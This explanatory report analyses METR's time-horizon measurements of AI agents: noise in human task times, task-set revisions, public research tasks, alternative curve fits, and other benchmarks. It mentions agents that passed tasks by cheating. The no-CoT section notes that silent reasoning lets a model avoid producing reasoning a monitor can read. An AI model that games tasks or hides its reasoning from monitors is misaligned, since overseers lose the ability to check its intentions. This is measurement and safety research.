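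| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Without noise | 80% horizon | Without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 1 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min |

The adjustment lowers the range of 50% horizons from 8.4–12 hours to 6.8–7.9 hours. The shared-slope estimate hardly changes because it draws on all the models, including many with horizons far below the noisy top of the set. The other curves' estimates move close to it, which is some evidence that its lower figure was more accurate.

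SIMEX extrapolates to a noise level for which there are no data. When METR added as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, Opus 4.6's horizon rose by between 0% and 150%. METR guesses that noise in the task lengths inflates the strongest models' 50% horizons and that these should be cut by about 30%, though it could not rule out any cut from zero to 60%. It thinks 80% horizons should perhaps be 20% longer. The adjustment made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon of any model before Opus 4.5.

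### Running out of hard tasks

Only five of TH1.1's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. A task set can measure a model's horizon only if the model fails enough of the longer tasks, and by early 2026 the best models failed very few. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a LessWrong post by a METR researcher, Opus 4.6 completed more than 80% of the tasks, and the leading models could reliably do all but about a dozen.

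This saturation stretches the confidence interval mostly upwards. When METR's resampling leaves out most of the tasks Opus 4.6 fails, the success curve barely declines and reaches 50% only far beyond the longest task. Samples that include more of its failures still contain many successes on long tasks, which keep the horizon from falling far. The interval therefore runs from 5.3 hours, the estimate divided by 2.3, to 66 hours, 5.5 times the estimate. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," Rein wrote about the result, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported.

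Adding long tasks narrows the interval. With the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1, the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. With the 31 in TH1.1, it was 2.3 times. Opus 4.6 came out a week after METR announced this improvement, and its interval was wider than the narrowed one for Opus 4.5.

Near the 50% point, a small difference in pass rate makes a large difference to the horizon. If the pass rate there changes by Δp, the horizon changes by a factor of about

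e^(4Δp/β)

*How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of late 2025. One extra success in 14 raises the pass rate by seven percentage points. With β at 0.8, this would lengthen the horizon by about 43% if those 14 tasks alone determined it. The real effect is smaller because the fit also uses the other tasks, but one or two tasks can still make an ordinary release look like a jump.

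An agent tends to pass a given task every time or fail it every time, so a fifth or sixth attempt adds little information about its horizon, and METR needs different tasks to learn more. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were.

The METR researcher estimated that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. Models may also saturate the new set before it is finished.

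### What happens to the doubling time

In a re-analysis of November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through to the trend, which METR's usual intervals leave out. The re-analysis also accounted for the small number of attempts per task, tasks nobody completed, and the attempts METR discards because they failed. The doubling time stayed within 10%, while individual horizons moved far more.

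| Change to the human times | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in each task's length | intervals 14% wider |
| Take failed human attempts into account | 28–47% longer |
| Shift all times by the typical spread between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter |

Counting failed attempts lengthens the horizons because someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take more than six hours. The HCAST contributor explained that leaving these attempts out can hide large differences between tasks. If a task takes some people one hour and others up to 100, but only those who need less than ten hours ever finish, its recorded length will be about the same as that of a task that never takes more than ten hours. But people often give up for reasons unrelated to difficulty, so ErnestScribbler's longer horizons are not necessarily more accurate.

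These changes barely alter the doubling time because they affect old and new models in nearly the same way. If including failures lengthened GPT-2's horizon by only 28% and the newest model's by the full 47%, the difference would be a fifth of a doubling, compared with nearly 12 doublings from GPT-2 to o3. Using the arithmetic mean of human times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%, according to Kwa, and would also leave the slope nearly unchanged.

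Kwa made a similar argument about errors that do depend on task length. METR's tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in human time, or 13 doublings, so even if the lengths of the longest tasks were overestimated by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the long-run doubling time would be off by less than a tenth. The argument is weaker for short periods. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, pointed out that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the long tasks lack measured human times. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 nine months later, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320, doubling every 3.7 months. If the task lengths behind the 320-minute figure were overestimated by a factor of 1.5, the doubling time for that period would be 4.9 months.

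The remaining bias is that more skilled people may have done the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this. More skilled people finish sooner, so the hard tasks would look shorter than they would be for the people who did the easy ones. If the people timed on 12-hour tasks work twice as fast as those timed on three-minute tasks, the trend since GPT-4 is missing a doubling, and a measured doubling time of 131 days should be about 116. Real progress would then be faster than METR's trend. Overestimating the length of long tasks would have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error is larger.

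### Which jumps could be errors

Opus 4.6's jump is the easiest to attribute to noise and fitting choices. Its noise-adjusted horizon of 7.6 hours is only 1.4 times Opus 4.5's, slightly less than the trend predicts. Opus 4.5's horizon may also need a small downward adjustment, which would raise the ratio a little, but not enough to restore the jump. Opus 4.6 also did well on METR's public research tasks, and its horizon is 40% shorter without the public tasks, which points to the same conclusion.

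Claude Mythos Preview is a harder case, because the evidence for its jump is an 80% horizon 2.7 times that of Opus 4.6. If a few failures on easy tasks halved Opus 4.6's measured 80% horizon, the true ratio would be only 1.3, less than the trend predicts for two months. But then Opus 4.6 would have made a large jump in 80% horizon in February. From GPT-5.2 to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon rose from 55 minutes to 186 in four months, a factor of 3.4, compared with 1.9 on trend. Fitting errors could more easily shift this gain between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview than remove it, unless they also lowered GPT-5.2's 80% horizon.

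Errors in the longest tasks explain little of the earlier candidate jumps. o3's two-hour horizon has many tasks on both sides of it, and in that range the alternative curves disagree less and noise in the task lengths makes no substantial difference. o3 may still have done well by chance on these particular tasks, as any single release can. GPT-4's ninefold gain over GPT-3.5 depends on tasks that take people seconds or minutes, so overestimating the lengths of long tasks can't explain it.

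These errors can also make a steady exponential trend appear to bend upwards. They lengthen the newest horizons most, and they did so as the strongest models approached the limit of TH1.1. A bend that depends on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is therefore weak evidence of superexponential growth. A real bend could also be missed once horizons pass 16 hours.

The faster trend since 2023 is much harder to attribute to noise. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 6.5 times in 32 months. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, it would have doubled 4.6 times. Errors in task lengths could explain the difference only if METR overestimated five-hour tasks by a factor of 3.7 relative to three-minute ones, so that tasks listed at 320 minutes really took people about 86. METR has human times for roughly 70% of the tasks between one minute and eight hours, and although a single estimate can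 easily be that wrong, the times for nearly all of the longer tasks would have to be wrong in the same direction.

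## How the choice of tasks and the human-time scale shape the curve

Even if METR knew exactly how long each task takes a human, the shape of its curve would depend on which tasks are in the set and on whether doubling the human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount at every length. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the trend became steeper even though the models had not changed. A handful of research problems account for most of Opus 4.6's apparent jump a month later. The time scale is uneven between 2 and 30 minutes, a range frontier models crossed in 2023 and 2024, but this probably explains little of the speed-up.

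### The same models on revised tasks

TH1.1 expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks, of which only 102 were unchanged from the first version. METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had passed its quality checks since that version, removed 15 tasks and altered 53. Of the altered tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time and 13 both. Most of the removals and alterations dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that agents could easily pass by cheating.

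The table shows what this did to seven models, with horizons in minutes.

| Model | Release | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November version) | Nov 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
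| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

From the November version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 34-fold on the old tasks and 89-fold on the revised ones. METR had no rigid rule for selecting tasks. The pattern in the table would arise if the revised tasks were harder for AI than the old ones at lengths of a few minutes, and easier at lengths of a few hours.

The revision also changed the size of the steps between individual models. o3's time horizon went from 1.7 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's to 2.0 times. On the new tasks, o3 looks more like a jump and Opus 4.5 looks less like one.

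Even the exact dates of the 2023 lull depend on the choice of tasks. On TH1.1, the two versions of GPT-4 have almost the same horizon. On TH1, the later version's horizon was 57% longer, and the flat period came afterwards, between that version and GPT-4o (9.2 minutes) in May 2024. Growth was slow on both task sets over the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The horizon grew about 1.7-fold, compared with the fourfold growth that a seven-month doubling time predicts. The difference in dates between the task sets is a reason not to read much into a fitted break that falls in February 2024 rather than May.

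In January, METR also switched its testing software from Vivaria, its own system, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran three models on both task sets with both systems. Horizons are again in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
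| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The software makes little difference on the new tasks. On the old ones, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, perhaps because its prompts suited them. But the ratio between these two models' horizons nearly doubles when the tasks change, whichever software METR uses, and rises by only about a quarter when the software changes. The March version of GPT-4 is an even cleaner case because METR ran it on the new tasks with the old software before OpenAI withdrew the model, so the new software did not contribute to its 35% drop.

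### A few research problems and a twelve-hour horizon

METR keeps most of its tasks private so that companies can't train on them, but 34 of the 228 are public, along with their solutions. These include all five RE-Bench problems in TH1.1. In the March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, some up and some down. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

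METR then compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on the public tasks that the older model did not always pass.

| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for a small chat model (RE-Bench) | 0% | 100% |
| Code contest problems in Rust (RE-Bench) | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law experiment (RE-Bench) | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embedding (RE-Bench) | 50% | 100% |
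| Symbolic regression, level 2 (HCAST) | 0% | 83% |
| Local research question (HCAST) | 0% | 0% |

Total successes across the four RE-Bench rows rise from the equivalent of one task to almost four. Three extra successes among 228 tasks matter this much because these problems take people about a day each, and only 31 tasks in the set take eight hours or more. METR's weighting adds to their influence, since each RE-Bench problem is its own family and gets full weight, while a task in a family of 20 gets 22% of that.

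METR considers Opus 4.6's scores legitimate. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems. The problems involve optimizing something, and Opus 4.6 also did well on other tests of that kind. METR concluded that the case mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a model's measured horizon.

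Opus 4.5's horizon was 293 minutes after the March correction, and Opus 4.6's was about 2.5 times as long on the full task set. If removing the public tasks left Opus 4.5's horizon roughly unchanged, Opus 4.6's was about 1.5 times as long on the private tasks. A 4.3-month doubling time predicts the same increase over the two and a half months between the models, so there was no jump on those tasks.

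This doesn't make the private figure the true one, because optimizing code and training runs is real work, and Opus 4.6 apparently improved a great deal at it. A horizon averages over different kinds of work, with weights that depend on which tasks METR happened to have. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which uses mathematical programming puzzles, similarly treats fitted horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the family of tasks and the people who provide the human times. A sharp improvement at one kind of work will look like a general jump if that kind is common near the model's horizon, and like an ordinary release if it is rare.

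### When length and kind of work go together

Only six tasks in TH1 took people between two and four hours, and most were cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours but none of these six. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that Anthropic had been cautious about training its models in cybersecurity because the skills are dangerous. If so, that caution partly explains the model's horizon of about an hour. Opus 4.5's weak results in the same range nine months later fit this explanation. If a company changed such a policy, its next model's horizon could jump without much change in the model's other abilities.

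Witkin's *Against the METR graph* raises two objections that bear on the slope. The first is that AI companies' training data probably contain solutions to many HCAST tasks. This would inflate results on those tasks, but it would make growth look faster only if it helped newer models more than older ones. For every model except Opus 4.6, removing the public tasks had a small and inconsistent effect. This is evidence against a large distortion, though it is weaker evidence about private tasks that resemble problems people have solved online.

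Witkin's second objection is that many of the people METR timed were working outside their specialty. Experts would finish sooner, and Witkin expects them to save proportionally more time on long tasks, since there is little to save on very short ones. That would narrow the range of human times and make growth look slower. If experts were five times as fast on five-hour tasks but only twice as fast on three-minute ones, GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 would be 5.2 doublings apart instead of 6.5, and the average doubling time between them would rise from 151 days to 190.

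The evidence for that pattern is thin. When METR compared contractors with the staff who maintained its code, one of the largest gaps was on a fix that took the maintainer only five minutes. There is also a bias in the opposite direction. METR found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which Witkin cites as a sign of inflated times. Leaving out five minutes of this would halve the length of a ten-minute task but barely change the length of a five-hour one. Correcting for the bias would therefore stretch the scale by up to about one doubling and make growth look faster.

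### Difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's success curve assumes that each doubling of human time lowers the logarithm of an agent's odds by the same amount, whether the task goes from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by replacing the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve:

log-odds of success = α − β·f(log₂ t)

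Here α is the AI model's ability, t is the task's human time, f converts human time into difficulty, and β is the same for every AI model. If f is a straight line, this is METR's curve with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve built from several pieces, and required only that it never fall as tasks get longer.

They also fitted a fuller version based on item-response theory, a method from educational testing that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each student's ability together. METR's method bases a task's difficulty on its human time alone. In the fuller version, human time only partly predicts a task's difficulty, so a 20-minute task that nearly every model fails counts as hard.

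In both versions, difficulty rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A model can therefore increase its horizon tenfold in that range by handling only slightly harder tasks. On tasks left out of the fit, both versions predicted results better than the straight line on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those models' new horizons fell outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the curves nearly coincide.

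A flat stretch makes the horizon very sensitive to small gains. Suppose one model passes 50% of two-minute tasks and 46% of 30-minute tasks. Its 50% horizon is two minutes. A second model scores four percentage points higher on both, so its horizon is 30 minutes. METR's chart would show this small improvement as a fifteenfold jump. Nguyen and Fithian therefore recommend also plotting each model's success rate at fixed task lengths, such as 15 minutes and four hours, where a real jump should show up too.

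*BRIDGE* (2026), which uses AI results to predict human times, reports that a straight line fits the relationship on METR's tasks well, with an R² of 0.81. The line could still miss a flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, because that range covers fewer than four of the nearly 17 doublings between one second and 30 hours. The time people spend on instructions may partly explain the flat stretch, because it makes up so much of the human time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and has little to do with how hard the work is.

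### How much of the 2024 speed-up this explains

The frontier entered the flat stretch with GPT-4 in March 2023 and left it with o1, whose horizon was 38 minutes, in December 2024. GPT-4o, both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview came in between. Since most fitted breaks fall in 2024, it is tempting to conclude that growth sped up because tasks stopped getting harder. If ability improves steadily, then

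doublings per year = yearly gain in ability ÷ slope of f

so a stretch where f is a quarter as steep would make the horizon double four times as fast.

Nguyen and Fithian did not estimate how much of the speed-up this explains. METR's horizons suggest that it explains little. The frontier was already in the flat stretch in March 2023, yet its horizon doubled less than once in the next 14 months. It then doubled 2.7 times in the seven months from GPT-4o to o1, or once every 77 days. The flat stretch can't by itself explain both the slow growth in the first period and the fast growth in the second.

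Growth also stayed fast after the frontier had left the flat stretch. From o1 to GPT-5.2 a year later, the horizon rose from 38 minutes to 394, doubling about every 110 days at lengths where the human-time scale is close to even. From GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, when horizons were all under a minute, each doubling took about nine months. Growth therefore sped up a lot even if the flat stretch is left out, and the clearest evidence of this comes from 2025. In the seven months from GPT-4o to o1, the horizon doubled about 2.7 times. The 2025 pace would account for 1.9 of those doublings, and the flat stretch might explain the other 0.8.

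Even that is probably too much, because the flat stretch hardly affects METR's chart. METR fits a straight line in log time to all the tasks an agent attempts, so the horizon of a model like GPT-4o depends on its results on ten-second and four-hour tasks as well as ten-minute ones. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's horizons, after rescaling, match their own estimates of ability, α, almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. For the record-setting models since GPT-4, the two typically differ by about 12%, or a sixth of a doubling. METR's chart may be a better record of ability than of the task length at which models succeed half the time, which makes it more useful for judging jumps.

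The same problem could occur at the top of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty rises slowly with task length beyond that point, ordinary progress will look like a jump on longer tasks such as those in TH2, and if difficulty rises steeply, the same progress will look like a plateau.

### Where the short and long tasks meet

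*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) suggests that the 2024 speed-up could also come from combining very short SWAA questions with longer HCAST tasks. Lewis argues that HCAST tasks separate slightly better models from slightly worse ones more sharply. A longer task needs many steps to go right, so small differences multiply. A model that gets 95% of single steps right completes 36% of 20-step tasks, while one that gets 97% right completes 54%. Steady improvement would then look faster once models had mastered the SWAA questions and their measured progress depended on HCAST.

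Lewis sees the same thing in Epoch's Capabilities Index, where benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, because the index's statistical model may already correct for sharper benchmarks.

The switch from SWAA tasks to sharper ones doesn't fit the timing of the acceleration in time horizons well. SWAA tasks end at 30 seconds, and the frontier time horizon rose from 36 seconds to several minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023. The sharper tasks should have made growth look faster from then on, but the slow period came next. The effect is also probably too small to explain the whole acceleration. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 4.3 months means 63% more doublings per year.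 When Kwa and colleagues left out the SWAA tasks, growth was only about 20% faster, and part of that difference may reflect a real acceleration because they also looked at a later period. The switch between tasks could therefore explain perhaps a third of the 63% increase.

### Whether a jump has a fixed size

Lewis argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has an even scale. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but ten points on a benchmark, or one doubling of a time horizon, may not be the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. A higher score shows that one model is probably better than another, but not by how much. On this view, whether a release was a jump depends on the choice of scale, which can't be determined from the data.

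Opus 4.6's time horizon is 426 minutes longer than Opus 4.5's. That gain is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, which Lewis considers absurd as a description of capability. The same gain is 1.3 doublings, about a tenth of the 13 doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. Lewis also found that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a rise of about six percentage points in the share of METR's tasks that a model passes. On that scale, the exponential curve becomes two nearly straight lines, with a bend in 2024.

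Lewis suspects that the exponential trend comes mostly from how human completion times increase with task difficulty. The time a person needs for a task rises very steeply as it nears the limit of their ability. A doctoral student may solve in an hour a problem that would take a beginner weeks, without being hundreds of times better at mathematics. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, AI models that improve by equal steps will show exponentially growing horizons.

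In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, one of the people who built METR's task set partly defended treating equal ratios of human time as equal steps in difficulty. A complex task usually consists of several simpler ones, as a shopping trip consists of driving there, shopping and driving back. If each level of complexity contains a few tasks from the level below, human time multiplies from level to level. But this scale doesn't always produce a useful horizon, because human time predicts AI success poorly on some other benchmarks.

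This supports the logarithmic scale but doesn't prove that it is evenly spaced. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability agree with METR's horizons, but they don't prove it either. Their unit is the odds of passing METR's tasks, and Lewis objects that better odds on a test need not be proportional to whatever the test is meant to measure. A mild bend in the curve is especially sensitive to the spacing of the scale, because stretching one part slightly could straighten it.

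But much of the dispute about jumps can be settled without an even scale. In the discussion under *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a reader of Lewis's essay compared measuring capability with measuring temperature, where people made useful predictions even though different thermometers disagreed. A release can be compared with a forecast made on the same scale, whatever that scale is. Dates are even less dependent on the scale, because stretching the vertical axis doesn't change them. A new model took 14 months to raise METR's record by more than a few percent after GPT-4, but two months after Opus 4.6. So either GPT-4 was a much bigger step or progress was much slower after it, and lead times alone aren't enough to determine which.

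## What other benchmarks and records of agents at work show

Measurements that don't use METR's tasks also show fast exponential growth, at least for coding, mathematics and science questions. Large jumps are rarer. The clearest candidate is on tasks that models do without writing down any reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a horizon on these tasks perhaps five to 13 times as long as that of GPT-5.5, a model from that spring. Records of agents doing research at OpenAI show growth nearly as fast as METR's at a 50% success rate, but possibly much slower growth at 80%.

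### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

Progress accelerated on Epoch AI's mathematics and Capabilities indexes but not on its WeirdML index. None of the three measures tasks by how long they take people. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, applied that measure to nine other benchmarks that had published scores for many leading models and some way of estimating how long the tasks take people.

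For benchmarks with scores for single tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups, METR fitted a success curve much as it does for its own tasks, adjusting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Other benchmarks had only one overall percentage per model, which isn't enough to determine both a horizon and a slope. For those, METR assumed the average slope from its own tasks, at which each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 1.8, and found the horizon that would produce the published percentage. When METR tried this shortcut on its own tasks, the horizons were usually within 25% of those from the full fit.

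| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | separate method | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | not meaningful | – |

The levels are now long out of date, but they show how far apart two kinds of work can be. Horizons for computer use were about 50 times shorter than those for the first group, a gap of 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use would reach a given horizon a little under two years after the first group, even if both improved equally fast. Part of that gap may have had little to do with reasoning. In one computer-use benchmark's own analysis, 75% of the failures examined were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks.

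METR found no meaningful time horizon for questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos shorter than two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so its score would drop below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. A time horizon is useful only when longer tasks are harder, and questions about long videos aren't much harder than questions about short ones.

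The doubling times are rough. METR tested its shortcut on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems for which it also had fuller data. The shortcut overestimated growth because success on those problems falls much more steeply with length than it assumes. If a model's success rate on problems of one length rises from 50% to 80%, its horizon has grown by 2.3 doublings at the assumed slope, but by only 1.2 if the true slope is twice as steep. The LiveCodeBench data also began with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model. METR thought the larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have scored much higher, so starting with Haiku may have made growth look faster still.

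METR found exponential or slightly faster growth in every domain, with no clear slowdown. But most of the benchmarks cover too narrow a range of task lengths to reveal a step or a bend. For the AIME, a mathematics contest, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. That range spans 2.3 doublings, so if the frontier horizon doubles every three months, it crosses the range in about seven months. Horizons outside the range are extrapolated. METR also suspected that people build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, which would bias the whole collection towards fast growth.

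### Horizons without written reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. *Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, measured what they can do without doing so. In 31 of its benchmarks, the model must immediately answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), so it has only one pass through its network to work out the answer. Six more require a longer answer, such as a program, also without reasoning first. The horizon estimates again account for lucky guesses.

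The measure matters for safety because developers read models' written reasoning for signs of dangerous intentions. A model that can do half an hour's worth of human thinking without writing it down has less need to produce reasoning that a monitor can read.

Using models released from 2019 to April 2026, the *Think Fast* team forecast that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade. GPT-5.5 was at 3.0 minutes, so the forecast implied about one doubling a year, or slightly less. In September the team tested GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts the model's horizon between eight minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning.) The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from mathematics tasks alone.

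At the forecast pace, the horizon would have been about four minutes by September, so the new estimate is roughly four to ten times that. Of METR's 13 record-setting models from 2023 to 2025, GPT-4 was the furthest above their trend line, at 2.6 times the line's value.

#### How much of the step depends on the fit

The estimate of 15 to 40 minutes depends partly on invented data. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and the suite has few long questions, so a success curve fitted to the real results hardly falls as questions get longer. To make it fall, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks, whose questions would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get every question wrong. The table shows the results with and without these benchmarks.

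| Benchmarks in the fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 31 single-token benchmarks | 2.5 hours | 60 seconds |
| The same plus ten imaginary ones | 19 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| All 37 real benchmarks | 4.1 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| The same plus ten imaginary ones | 25 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

In the first row, β is only 0.28, which makes the curve so flat that a rise of five percentage points in the pass rate near the 50% point doubles the horizon. The 80% horizon is much steadier because the suite has many short questions around that length, but the team did not publish an 80% figure for GPT-5.5 alongside it.

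One reader objected that the imaginary failures contradict the fitted curve and so need some other justification. The team replied that the curve is not very informative when a model gets nearly everything right, and that Astra still fails many short puzzles, such as sudoku, whose longer versions would surely be harder. The median estimate depends a good deal on the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks, ranging from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours across the combinations the team tried.

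Astra's horizon could be estimated separately on sixteen benchmarks. The median of those estimates was two to three minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall figure, which would suggest no jump. But this median is biased against finding a jump because it excludes the benchmarks that Astra has saturated, including several where it improved most.

The raw scores need no curve and no imaginary questions, and they are better evidence.

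| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Harder grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| School exam questions, multiple choice | 81% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Spotting sabotage from an agent's actions | 56% | 54% |

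Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with a median lead of 12 percentage points. The team gave Astra a different prompt to help it answer immediately, and took one answer per question instead of eight. Neither change seems likely to account for a rise from 1% to 55%. The jump is therefore probably real, although the estimate of its size in minutes rests on one new model and could be off by a factor of several.

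#### Design or training

The gains are largest on tasks that require several steps in sequence. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake. An ordinary language model has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones before it, so the number of sequential steps it can do in a single pass is limited. A network with more layers, or one that runs some layers repeatedly, could do longer chains of reasoning before its first token. This design change would cause a level shift, and other companies' models would show the same shift only after they adopted a similar design.

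Better training could produce the same scores by teaching a network of the same depth to use its layers more efficiently or to skip steps. The team's experiment with filler tokens doesn't show which explanation is right. When the researchers added a meaningless count from 1 to 500 after each question, Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by 12 points. In an ordinary model, extra tokens allow more parallel calculation but not a longer sequence of steps, so some of Astra's silent ability must come from parallel calculation. Astra already had a perfect score on the lookup task, so filler tokens could not raise it.

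The timing gives some support to training as the explanation. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and METR found that OpenAI's progress in it accelerated around March 2026. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that mostly public information explains the jump. OpenAI, gw argued, had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, followed by several larger training runs. gw called this the "null hypothesis to beat" without claiming certainty. The argument was about text prediction, not silent reasoning, but a model that must answer in one pass depends heavily on what it learned in pretraining. If gw is right, much of Astra's improvement came from applying the accumulated research all at once, and we would expect the next models to improve more slowly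 from the higher level.

A step of this kind may be a different size on METR's chart. METR's agents can write out any amount of reasoning, so a model that no longer needs a page of notes to solve a problem may become faster without being able to do longer tasks.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. Companies' records of their own agents avoid that problem because the tasks are whatever the staff wanted done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) described how the company used an AI classifier to sort its researchers' requests by how long a person would need and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

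A second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, gave success rates without any human help. According to EconoTimes in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI had updated its method for this comparison, so the figures don't continue the earlier series.

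Two bands are the minimum needed to fit METR's success curve. The lower half of the table uses the geometric midpoint of each band, 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope of the success curve (β) | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

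The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew by only 30%, which would mean doubling about every 19 months. Agents improved more on the longer band than on the shorter one, so the curve became flatter, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks. If the curves for both months had the same slope, both horizons would have doubled about every three and a half months. The 80% figures are also extrapolations to far below two hours, so the data for these two bands are compatible with almost any growth in reliability on short tasks.

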